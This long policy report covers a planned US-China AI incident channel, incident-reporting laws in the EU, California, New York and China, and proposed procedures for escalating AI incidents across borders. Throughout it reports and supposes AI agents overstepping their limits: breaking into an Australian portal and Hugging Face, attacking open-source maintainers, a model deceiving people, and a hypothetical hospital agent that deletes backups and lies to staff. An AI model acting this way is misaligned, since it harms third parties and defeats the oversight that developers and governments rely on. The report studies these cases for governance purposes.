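"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That claim isn't in the Chinese text. The term is probably just branding, but someone reading the American text literally could argue that the channel excludes accidents with today's ordinary models. Neither text defines "incident".

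The two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). It isn't clear whether a government should use the AI incident channel or the military one if, say, a military drone's AI malfunctions.

### What November settled

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and repeated that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

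Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication about AI's security risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump suggested cooperation on superintelligence. The Chinese account mentions neither the incident channel nor a separate session of the dialogue. Officials may have discussed both privately, but there is no public evidence that the promised November round took place, that anybody exchanged testing methods or that the channel opened.

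Bessent announced one result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons. But Xinhua reports only a general remark by Xi about human control, so Beijing may not regard it as an agreement about military decisions.

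In the same interview, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. Such attacks seem a natural subject for an incident channel. Bessent did not say whether Washington had already raised particular cases with Beijing privately. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the channel might cover

Bessent spoke of threats to national security in September and of serious incidents in November, but neither phrase helps an official much in deciding whether to send a message. The most detailed public definition is in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They propose covering sudden events in which an AI system endangers life or property and which require an urgent, large-scale response.

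Most of this year's cases would fall short of that threshold. AISI stopped its July runs before they caused any known damage, and OpenAI's agent took statistics and credentials from the Australian portal without endangering anyone. The attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents comes closer. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking would not qualify, because it is a test result about what the model could do rather than an event. A high threshold would stop officials from flooding each other with trivial reports, but it would also give them little practice using the channel. Elmgren and Koh therefore also want regular non-emergency exchanges, which would be a better place for an evaluator's finding.

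It is also unclear whether each government may warn only about its own country's models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Bessent wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly when something serious happened with "its models". Read literally, this means each would report only accidents involving its own country's models. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Russian state media report of the 10 November speech, instead reports Bessent as saying that either side could promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, without specifying whose models.

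The narrow version would still be useful. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack by the American government, and a quick message from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington would have to know about the break-in first, and OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice what its agent had done in Australia.

The broad version would also let evaluators send warnings through their governments. When CAISI and AISI found that Kimi K3 could attack weakly defended company networks, Moonshot had not yet released the weights. A warning to Beijing would have reached a government with power over Moonshot, whereas publishing the result put only public pressure on the company. The Chinese government might have ignored the warning or treated it as an attempt to hold back a competitor, but it would have had the chance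 to act. A Chinese evaluator that found a dangerous jailbreak in an American model could also ask its government to pass on the warning, without having to contact a company that bars Chinese users.

Some incidents will involve neither country's models. A 2024 Lawfare article described a scenario in which China learns that an AI from a third country is gathering money on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure, and suggested that Beijing might then want to call Washington. A British or Japanese evaluator has no access to a bilateral channel, so it would have to persuade one of the two governments to relay its finding.

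### Who would answer, and what they would owe

Bessent leads the American side of the talks, but the Treasury has few staff for this and little experience with AI. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department should run the American end of the channel, since it already helps staff the nuclear-risk link with Russia, and that CAISI should supply the technical knowledge. On the Chinese side, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

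These choices make sense, but each government would have to write its messages on the assumption that the other's spies might read them. The Cyberspace Administration works with CNCERT/CC, the national response team whose database Chinese intelligence can see. China could raise a similar concern about the United States, where the NSA helps decide which models count as dangerous.

Neither text requires the receiver to answer, and Beijing has left American calls unanswered, including after American planes bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a mid-air collision near Hainan Island in 2001. A call on the two countries' military telephone line needs 48 hours' notice. Elmgren and Koh want the AI channel to be voluntary and free of enforceable commitments, which should make it easier to agree on. The governments could still follow the UN's guidance on cyberattacks and promise to acknowledge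 each message, perhaps within a day.

### How ambitious to be

MacCarthy and Schonander want regular meetings between specialists, in which each country describes how it tests models and reduces risks. Neither would change its policy in return for a concession. They would leave chip controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would not let the United States use the talks to press China to restrict open-weight models. They allow for a commitment by the two countries to contact each other between meetings about anything urgent.

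This might keep the talks alive through the next trade dispute. But it would be awkward for American evaluators, because their most alarming findings about Chinese models concern open weights. An official could discuss how to make such models safer, but asking Beijing to delay a release would come close to the pressure that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

The Asia Society paper identifies a more practical obstacle. In both countries, the people who know how to test models often lack authority, while those in charge often can't judge a test. CAISI has the expertise but can't stop a release. Its nearest Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The paper argues that support from the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless institutions can follow up. Whoever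 received CAISI's warning about Kimi K3, for example, would need someone to repeat the test and someone else with the authority to make Moonshot act.

But building those institutions could take years, and models are improving every few months. Elmgren and Koh accept that both countries have weak systems for collecting incident reports at home, but think fixing them first would take too long. Using a channel may also show officials which institutions they lack. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency.

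Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a way to form that habit, based on the two militaries' standing talks about safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set up notification procedures and review incidents together. The reviews could be the most valuable part, because each government would learn whether its warnings had been clear, accurate and quick enough.

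### Reciprocity and its limits

Chinese scholars mostly support a narrow arrangement of this sort, but they want it to work in both directions. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue* collects several of their views from around the May summit. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks the United States had defined alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack, and suggested joint or parallel exercises. Her colleague Sun Chenghao told Lim and Kok that a notification system doesn't require trust at the start, only that both countries accept they are vulnerable.

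Full reciprocity is unlikely while Chinese evaluators can't get models like Mythos. The Asia Society paper notes that when Chinese researchers ask for access to American models to assess their safety, people in Washington can easily interpret this as a request for American technology. But the United States could offer reciprocal warnings without sharing any models. If it wanted Beijing to take CAISI's findings about Z.ai seriously, it could start by reporting what American agents had done to Chinese systems.

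Sceptics doubt that either government will use the channel much. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the countries could easily create the channel but might not use it effectively, and that it left out the private sector. That omission is serious because the companies usually have the transcripts and are the only ones that can change a model quickly. Jeffrey Prescott, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, thought the Washington summit might be remembered as a "fatal blunder" because the leaders had chosen ceremony over action. Some Chinese commentators suspected that Washington wanted talks only because it feared losing the AI race, according to Asia Times (2026).

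The sceptics have the stronger case so far, because more than two months after the agreement nobody outside government could tell whether the channel existed. But a channel for warnings takes little effort to maintain, and it can be worth having even if it doesn't slow the AI race.

### What rivals can safely tell each other

Some safety research also makes models more capable, so each government has reason to be careful about what it shares. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four dangers of cooperation. Cooperation may advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in software the two countries build together.

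Their example of the first danger is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. It makes models both better behaved and more useful, so a country that shared an improved version would help its rival make better products. By contrast, in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear explosion. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

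Bucknall and colleagues conclude that shared protocols, and ways to verify what another country is doing with AI, may be especially suitable for cooperation. An incident channel needs shared protocols, and two governments can agree on a message form without revealing anything about their models. The contents of a message need more care. Singer would let the countries discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. He would not let them share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the prompts they use to extract sensitive data.

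The table applies these concerns to things that a warning, or an exchange about testing, might include.

| Information | What a rival could gain from it |
|---|---|
| The model's name and version, and what it did | Little |
| The times and network addresses of an attack | Little about the model, but perhaps a hint of how the sender monitors its networks |
| How to organise a red team | Better testing, and perhaps somewhat better products |
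| A working jailbreak | A way to misuse the model until the developer blocks it |
| Test questions about biological or nuclear weapons | Dangerous specialist knowledge |
| Hacking scores for an unreleased model | An idea of how far ahead the other country is |

The Asia Society paper suggests that biological and nuclear risks may be the easiest topics to start with, since neither government wants terrorists to get such weapons. Bucknall and colleagues use tests for the same risks as an example of work that could leak national security information. Both points can be right if officials discuss how they run the tests without sharing the test questions.

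Hacking is harder to discuss because the two governments hack each other. The June executive order also keeps the American benchmark for hacking ability secret, which limits what Bessent's officials could say about their own tests. If an American AI agent got into a Chinese hospital's network, they could still tell Beijing it was there and which addresses to block, information the hospital would need long before the model's benchmark score.

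## What the law requires developers to report, and to whom

A government can pass on a warning only if somebody has told it what happened, and an AI model's developer usually knows first. By December 2026 the European Union, California and China had laws requiring developers to report some incidents, and New York's was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The European and American laws mostly require a report once a model has seriously hurt somebody or broken something important. Evaluators try to find dangerous behaviour before it does such harm, so these laws usually don't cover their findings.

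### The European Union

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of its duties unless their models are among the most capable, so a Chinese developer that releases a very strong open-weight model may have to report too. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act's amended text. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* says the changes took effect on 27 July.

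Under the Act, a serious incident is a malfunction or other event involving an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A test result doesn't qualify, because the harm must already have happened. A failed attack probably doesn't qualify either. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so if an agent stole patients' records from a European health service, the developer would probably have to report it under the clause on fundamental rights, even if nobody was hurt.

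Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Developers' duties for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

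The Act sets no deadline in days for these reports, but the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) does. Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Meta refused.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
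| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. The deadlines run from the day it learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI's agent had broken into a European portal instead of the Australian one, the deadlines would not have started running for almost eight weeks.

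The Code also covers near misses, but only weakly, because it leaves the judgement to the developer, which has the most to lose from a bad finding. If the developer judges that a near miss has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe enough, it updates the safety documents it has filed with the AI Office (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*).

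The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the July changes gave businesses more time to comply with most of them. Two of these rules would also be useful for general-purpose models. One lets a company send an incomplete first report, which would have answered OpenAI's excuse that it needed more facts. The other requires a company to tell the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could spoil the investigation. Without such a rule, a developer could retrain a model before anyone outside the company had repeated the test.

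Under a third rule, a company that made both the high-risk system and the model inside it normally reports to the AI Office, which must inform the country where the company or its legal representative is based. If the company's representative were in Dublin and an accident happened in Greece, the AI Office would have to tell the Irish authorities, but the rule doesn't expressly require anybody to tell the Greek ones.

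### What the AI Office can do with a finding

The AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test the model itself. It can also request that the developer fix, restrict or withdraw the model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these requests by fining developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers.

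The Act also lets outsiders raise concerns with the AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can send it a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete risk across the EU, and the office can respond by evaluating the model. A British evaluator could take its finding to the panel. Businesses that build on a model can complain to the office about its developer, and anybody can complain to a national regulator. But either complaint has to allege a breach of the Act, and a model can behave dangerously without its developer having broken any rule.

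Developers based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU whom the AI Office can contact. This should prevent the Australian episode from happening in reverse, with an urgent official message sitting in a company's general inbox.

Sending information out of the EU is harder for the AI Office. Under Article 78(5), the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" in other countries if they have agreed adequate confidentiality arrangements with them. They don't have to share anything, and neither AISI nor CAISI is a regulator. On a strict reading, the AI Office couldn't use this clause to send AISI a developer's confidential incident report, even if AISI had found the fault. Another paragraph protects the authorities' existing rights to issue warnings across borders, so the office could probably still send a general warning that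 leaves out the company's secrets.

The Act also excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests in "real world conditions". It is debatable whether that exception covers an unreleased agent that a company has given access to the open internet.

### California

California's law, known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Its text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

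- Somebody tampers with or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true. The law defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.
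- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before a model has done any harm, so it comes closest to what evaluators look for. But the law excludes deception during an evaluation designed to bring it out. The exclusion is understandable, because without it a developer might have to file a report every time one of its own tests worked, but it also exempts the setting in which people are most likely to discover a deceptive model.

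AISI designed its July tests to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not have covered Mythos 5's deception. Anthropic probably had no duty to report it anyway, because the model deceived strangers rather than Anthropic.

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority with jurisdiction. The law doesn't limit this to American authorities, so for a danger in Manchester the appropriate authority might be the British police. The 24-hour rule is the only part of the law that could lead a developer to warn another country directly.

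The public can report incidents too, and the law's text doesn't limit this to Californians, so AISI could presumably file a report. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

California may share the reports it receives with the state legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government, but the law doesn't list foreign governments. The state's public records law doesn't apply to the reports, so a foreign evaluator couldn't use it to request a copy. From 2027 the state must produce a yearly summary without company names, which will be too late and too vague to serve as a warning.

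The largest developers must also send the office regular summaries of any catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their models internally. This requirement at least covers the kind of work OpenAI's agent was doing when it broke into the Australian portal. These companies face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to report an incident, which is about what OpenAI was spending every two days to search its old records.

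### New York, and Washington's attempt to override the states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers much less time. Its final version, signed on 27 March 2026, requires them to disclose incidents within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers report to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. The act covers almost the same four kinds of incident as California's law and sets the same 24-hour limit when somebody's life is in danger, according to an online encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

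Most large American developers will soon have to report the same incident to two state offices on different deadlines. They will probably follow New York's three-day deadline. That is a reasonable time for a first warning, though neither law requires the developer to warn the victim.

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state regulation of AI. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act within days of the order, as the National Law Review noted.

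California's office may accept a federal rule as a substitute for the state's if it is at least about as strict, even if the rule sends no reports to California. New York's office will also be able to approve federal alternatives, according to the law firm Davis Polk. This could be an improvement for a foreign government, because the federal government has embassies, intelligence partners and a planned AI channel with China, which California's emergency office lacks. But the federal government could keep the reports to itself, and it has already asked companies to keep new models from AISI for a time.

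Another, less discussed exception in SB 53 applies where the law strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If CAISI's testing agreements count as contracts and forbid a company to disclose test results, the company might not have to report those results to California. The full terms of the agreements aren't public.

### China

China has the shortest deadlines. The Cyberspace Administration's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect on 1 November 2025. They cover anyone who runs a network or provides online services in mainland China, including AI companies. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report a serious incident to their supervising department and the police. Most other companies have four hours to report it to the provincial internet regulator. An incident counts as serious if, for example, it leaks the personal information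 of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than five million yuan (about $700,000).

Four hours is too little time to work out what an AI agent has done. OpenAI was still wrong about the stolen credentials after four weeks. The Chinese rules allow for this by letting a company report the basic facts first and the cause later. They also let the authorities reduce or waive punishment for a company that took sensible precautions, reported promptly and limited the damage. Australia's reviewers similarly recommended legal protections for companies that report.

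But these rules are about damage to networks and data, so a model that lies to its users without breaking anything would probably not count. China's 2023 rules on generative AI go further in one respect. A company that offers a chatbot to the Chinese public must report users who employ it for illegal activities, however small the harm, and any illegal content the model produces. This covers a criminal's attempt to plan a cyberattack but also banned political speech, so the authorities may receive many reports unrelated to safety. China's separate rules on software flaws may also cover some AI findings.

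None of these rules clearly requires a Chinese developer to tell anybody when its agent damages a network abroad. If an American agent broke into a large Chinese hospital's network, the hospital would have to report the damage, but the American developer probably would not have to. The Chinese government could learn of the break-in within hours, possibly weeks before the developer did.

### Twenty places without a leading developer

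Most countries have neither a leading AI developer nor rules like these. Schwab and colleagues studied nineteen such countries, including Britain, India and Japan, together with the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, legal databases and regulators' websites, read the original texts and found 101 relevant laws, bills, codes and strategies. They recorded a rule as missing only after completing the search, and had outside experts check the results for each place.

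Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own and relied on EU law. Many of the others' rules were advice, unfinished bills or duties on someone other than the developer. India's cyber response team, for instance, expects to be told within six hours about attacks that use AI. The researchers found no binding duty in force outside the EU for developers to report serious AI incidents. Britain had only non-binding guidance, although its MPs want mandatory reporting.

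The paper is a working draft, and it leaves out national security rules and cyber laws that don't single out AI. For example, Swiss operators of critical infrastructure have had to report cyberattacks to their government within 24 hours since April 2025, and an attack by an AI agent would presumably count. "No duty" in the study therefore means no duty written with this kind of AI in mind. The gap is still serious, because the victim of an attack often can't tell that an AI model was behind it.

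Schwab and colleagues also observe that every reporting duty they found covers only what the reporting party controls. A developer reports on its own model, and a business on its own use of one. Nobody has to collect the reports and look for patterns. If models from three companies failed in the same way, each company could file a report without anybody noticing the connection.

One of their own examples is a partial exception, because it requires one party to report on another. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks and other firms to report suspected uses of deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings) by their customers. Banks have reported customers' suspicious payments for decades. Lawmakers could put a similar duty on AI evaluators, but they would have to write it carefully, because developers might cooperate less with an evaluator that had to report every finding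 to a government.

### One finding under several laws

Suppose AISI tests a large Californian company's model, which businesses in the EU already use to manage their computer systems. In a simulated hospital, the model deletes the backup files by mistake and then lies to the staff about it. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, and both state laws cover it.

None of these laws requires AISI to report the result to anyone, because AISI neither made the model nor sells it. If AISI tells the company, the company must consider whether the result undermines what it told the AI Office about the model's safety. If the company decides that it doesn't, it need do nothing more. The company doesn't have to report the result to California either, because the model hurt nobody and lied to the hospital's staff rather than to its developer.

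A month later the model does the same thing in a real hospital in Germany. The company's duties depend on how much harm follows.

| Result in the German hospital | Report to the EU's AI Office | Report to California | Report to New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff restore the files and nobody is hurt | Probably none | None | None |
| Vital systems are permanently disrupted, but nobody is hurt | Within 2 days | None, unless the damage exceeds $1 billion | Probably the same as California |
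| A patient dies | Within 10 days, or 2 if vital systems are also permanently disrupted | Within 15 days, if this counts as losing control of the model | Within 72 hours, on the same condition |

California's law doesn't define loss of control, so the company could argue that its model had made a mistake while doing its assigned job and that nobody had lost control of it. The lie to the staff would weaken that argument.

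EU cybersecurity law also requires the hospital to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, so the German authorities might well hear about it before the AI Office does. However, the hospital may think it has an ordinary computer failure. AISI's test result would help it find the cause, but the law doesn't require anyone to share that result with the hospital.

British hospitals may be running the same model. None of these laws requires the company, the AI Office or either American state to warn them, or to tell AISI that the behaviour it found in a test has now killed somebody. The company could do so voluntarily. AISI could warn the hospitals about its original finding, but it might need the company's permission if their agreement keeps test results confidential.

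## Proposed procedures for passing findings across borders

If an AI model's mistake killed a patient in Germany, no AI law now in force would require anyone to warn British hospitals using the same model. Researchers have proposed several procedures that could help close this gap. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed one, a series of checks for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. The paper draws on European and Californian reporting rules and on how public health, aviation and banking handle emergencies. Five of its six authors belong to the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, and the sixth to The Future Society, a non-profit.

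### Eight checks

The checks begin when somebody detects an incident. An assessor works through them in order, then escalates the incident, issues an alert or discards it. Escalating means calling for a joint response by several governments. An alert passes information to other countries or developers, or gets help for a country that needs it. The assessor discards less serious incidents, though a national authority may still deal with them.

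| Check | What the assessor asks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did an AI system contribute? | If clearly not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do the rules exclude this field, as some laws exclude military AI? | The authors propose no exclusions |
| 3. Immediate triggers | Has a model given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon? Have a dangerous model's weights escaped? Is the developer unable to confirm that it can stop the model? | Any yes: escalate |
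| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
| 5. Severity | How bad is the worst harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic)? | 4 or 5: escalate |
| 6. Spread | Has it harmed two or more countries? Is it spreading across borders? | Escalate if it has harmed two countries, or if the spread needs action abroad or does permanent harm. Other cross-border spread: alert |
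| 7. Permanence | Will permanent damage in one country affect others? | Yes: escalate |
| 8. Near miss | Could an incident that was narrowly averted have reached level 4 or 5, and could the same fault exist elsewhere? | Yes to both: alert. Otherwise discard |

Check 3 differs most from existing law, which usually requires a report only after someone has been harmed. A developer may know that a thief has copied its model but never learn what the thief did with it. Public health rules similarly require countries to report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization without waiting to see how far it spreads.

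Check 4 deals with incidents that look minor individually. The assessor looks back about 30 days for incidents with a shared technical cause, such as the same model or training data. The search goes back 60 days for incidents where people used different systems in a similar way, and 90 days for incidents where different models independently showed the same behaviour. The longer periods allow time to collect reports from several companies. A single developer can reliably search only for shared technical causes, so the other two searches need a central body that sees everyone's reports.

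For check 7, the assessor estimates how much of the damage nobody can undo, on a scale called D that runs from 0 (people can undo all of it) to 1 (they can undo none). The assessor considers in turn whether anybody can stop the harm, regain control of the model, restore the technical system, and repair the wider damage to society. The first answer may take hours and the last may take years. The authors relate D to the total loss, I, with a formula:

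I = (C × N × D) + Cᵣ

C is the cost to each affected party, N is the number of parties, and Cᵣ is the cost of adjusting to the new conditions. If an incident cost 1,000 businesses £10,000 each and a fifth of the damage were permanent, the loss would be £2 million plus Cᵣ. The formula is only illustrative. At the start nobody knows D, so the assessor uses the worst value consistent with the evidence. This is sensible for a possible catastrophe, but it makes false alarms likely, because early evidence seldom rules out a bad outcome.

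### Ten test cases

Gomez and colleagues tried the checks on ten cases.

| Case | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude Code against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including children | Escalate | Spread to at least 12 countries |
| Chatbots appeared to worsen some users' mental health | Escalate | Spread, with permanent harm |
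| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign using AI-written news | Escalate | Severity of the linked incidents |
| A Russian-linked network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severity of the linked incidents |
| A database exposed the accounts of AI agents on the site Moltbook | Alert | Near miss |
| An agent published an attack on a programmer who had rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
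| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No evidence that AI was involved |
| Israel's army reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |

Some of these results don't fit the paper's own rules. Check 2 excludes no field, yet the paper discards the Gaza case because it was military, although by its own estimate that case would have been the most severe of the ten. The severity scores are also inconsistent. The table of results puts the Grok images at level 3 when taken together, while the discussion puts them at level 4 or 5. The case escalates either way because the images spread so widely, but the inconsistency suggests that an official with an hour to decide will struggle to settle on a score.

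The exercise is a good way to find awkward rules, but it is weak evidence of how often the checks would give the right answer, because the authors chose and scored the cases themselves and the two Russian cases overlap.

Continuing harms could cause repeated false alarms. If a chatbot sold worldwide harms a small share of its users every week, it will always meet the test for cross-border spread. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which expect some fraud and raise the alarm when losses go above an agreed level. Developers would first have to measure such harms in the same way, which they don't do at present.

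A more basic problem for evaluators is that the checks start with an incident, and a test result usually isn't one. Check 8 is meant to cover hazards as well as near misses, but its questions are only about near misses.

### The British tests and the Australian break-in

The paper came out before OpenAI's agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal in June and AISI's agents attacked strangers in July 2026. Both incidents are a fair test of the paper's checks because the checks could not have been designed with them in mind. The scores below are estimates based on the public record.

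| Check | British tests | Australian portal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Scope | Included | Included |
| 3. Immediate triggers | No, since AISI stopped the agents within an hour of noticing | No sign that OpenAI had lost the ability to stop its agent |
| 4. Pattern | Yes, with the Hugging Face break-in | Yes, with Hugging Face and the British tests |
| 5. Severity | About 2 | About 2 or 3 |
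| 6. Spread | Arguable until AISI and GitHub had cleaned up | One country alone, but two as part of the pattern |
| 7. Permanence | No | No known effect abroad |
| 8. Near miss | Probably | Probably |
| Result | Alert, though perhaps escalate at first | Escalate as part of the pattern, otherwise probably alert |

The result for the British case depends on the date of the assessment. On 28 July the agents had stopped, but their malicious code and hidden instructions were still on GitHub, and AISI needed an American company's help to remove them. A strict assessor could escalate the case on the grounds that the danger was still spreading and needed action abroad. Once the clean-up had finished, by 4 August at the latest, only the near-miss check was left.

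That check is uncertain too, because the attack could have reached level 4 only if many people used the software. But the paper gave an alert to the case of the agent that attacked a programmer, because the harm could be severe if many agents behaved the same way. By that standard, the British incident deserves an alert too, particularly as models from two companies had gone out of bounds.

The two cases are similar in that both agents attacked volunteers who maintain open-source software. The paper states that a spike in attacks on maintainers would count as a pattern. But the first attack happened in February, about five months before the British one, and the longest search period is 90 days, so an assessor following the rules would have treated them as unrelated.

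OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than two weeks before the British incident, so the two incidents form a pattern. In July, though, the only confirmed victim in that pattern was American. The Australian break-in fell within the 60-day period, 36 days before AISI's agents first went out of bounds, but OpenAI hadn't noticed it yet. If it had, the pattern would have included victims in two countries and the British incident would have escalated too.

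The checks include no deadline, and Gomez and colleagues do not specify which institutions should send and receive a warning. If the assessor had 72 hours, as under New York's new law, AISI would have had until 31 July to alert CAISI, Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading developers, whose models might have the same fault. If the Danish-speaking maintainer lived in Denmark, the authorities there should also have received a warning. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI were working with AISI by 4 August, but there is no public record of a private warning to Denmark or to other developers.

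For the Australian break-in, the 72 hours would have started by 12 August, when OpenAI had a record of it. OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian and American governments by 15 August, whereas it actually emailed a public inbox on 10 September. It would also have been assessing its own agent's conduct. Looking at this break-in alone, it could have justified classifying it as an alert or even a discard. To reach the higher level, it would have had to connect the break-in with the one at Hugging Face, which nobody else could have done because only OpenAI knew about both.

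The Australian case also shows a gap in the design. The design is meant to alert a country when somebody abroad holds information it needs, or when it can't compel a foreign developer to act. Australia was in this position, but no check clearly leads to an alert. At check 6 the assessor considers whether the affected country can cope, but the written rules send an incident that has stopped spreading to check 7 whatever the answer. The gap would close if the assessor also asked whether the victim is in a different country from the company that holds the evidence. If so, the victim's government should get an alert, however low the severity score.

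### A clearing house for test results

An earlier proposal does cover test results. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted software's coordinated disclosure to AI models. "Dual-use" here means that an ability could help attackers but might also help defenders. Their process has three roles:

1. A finder, such as a developer, a private evaluator or a government institute, reports a dangerous ability to a coordinator.
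2. The coordinator, ideally an office in the US government, decides how serious the report is and who needs it.
3. Defenders, such as the agency responsible for that risk, other AI companies or firms that make DNA to order, check the finding and prepare.

In one hypothetical example, a developer notices during training that its model has become very good at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells the US cyber agency CISA. CISA confirms the result, and the government then uses the model to find and repair weak points. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect. The example assumes, optimistically, that power companies install patches quickly, but it shows why secrecy might be worthwhile even when nobody can remove the dangerous ability.

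A report would name the model and developer, list the tests and results, describe the planned safeguards and give the computing power used in training. It would leave out the model's design, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competitor. Under the proposal, Congress would set deadlines. The proposal cites as precedents an American law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyberattack, and guidelines that give federal agencies one hour.

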